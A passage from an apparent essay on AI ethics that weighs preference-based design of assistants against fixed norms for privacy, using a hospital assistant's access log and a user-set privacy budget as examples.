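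The usual reply is to count only *informed* preferences, meaning what she would choose if she understood the consequences. This is a good reply, but the agent can then no longer get its data from her taps, and somebody has to decide how much she must know for a choice to count as informed. A privacy budget is one practical solution. She could decide once, with the percentages in front of her, how sure the company may become. A filter could then enforce that considered preference over her momentary ones by blocking later disclosures that she would have approved one at a time.

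Norms can also apply when everyone directly involved would prefer to ignore them. Suppose Ms Okafor asks a nurse to look something up in her file without leaving an entry in the access log, and the nurse is happy to do it. The hospital's assistant should still record the access, because the log protects patients in general from staff who look at files without good reason. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Their proposal resembles contextual integrity.

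One reply from preference theorists is that choices already reflect norms. Lambert mentions economists who suspect that what researchers measure as preferences is partly people's sense of their duties and the law. An agent trained on the choices of conscientious nurses might therefore learn to keep the log. But the fitted score would mix the nurses' wishes with their duties, so if the hospital changed the rule, nobody could tell which part of the score to change.

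The stronger reply is that norms themselves rest on preferences. Patients want a hospital that logs every access, even if some of them would occasionally like an exception, and people who negotiate a standard presumably argue for what they want. This may well be true, and it would support the premise that disclosure is wrong only when it goes against what people want. But the conclusion about how to build the agent still doesn't follow. If patients prefer a rule without exceptions, designers can satisfy them by giving the assistant that rule rather than a score that would let it make an exception whenever the two people in the room agreed.

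Negotiated standards also have difficulties. Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide on ethical boundaries, given that views of what is ethical differ between cultures and change over time. A hospital would have to choose whom to consult and decide what to do when those people disagree. It would also have to keep asking patients what they prefer, so that it could revise its rules as their expectations changed.
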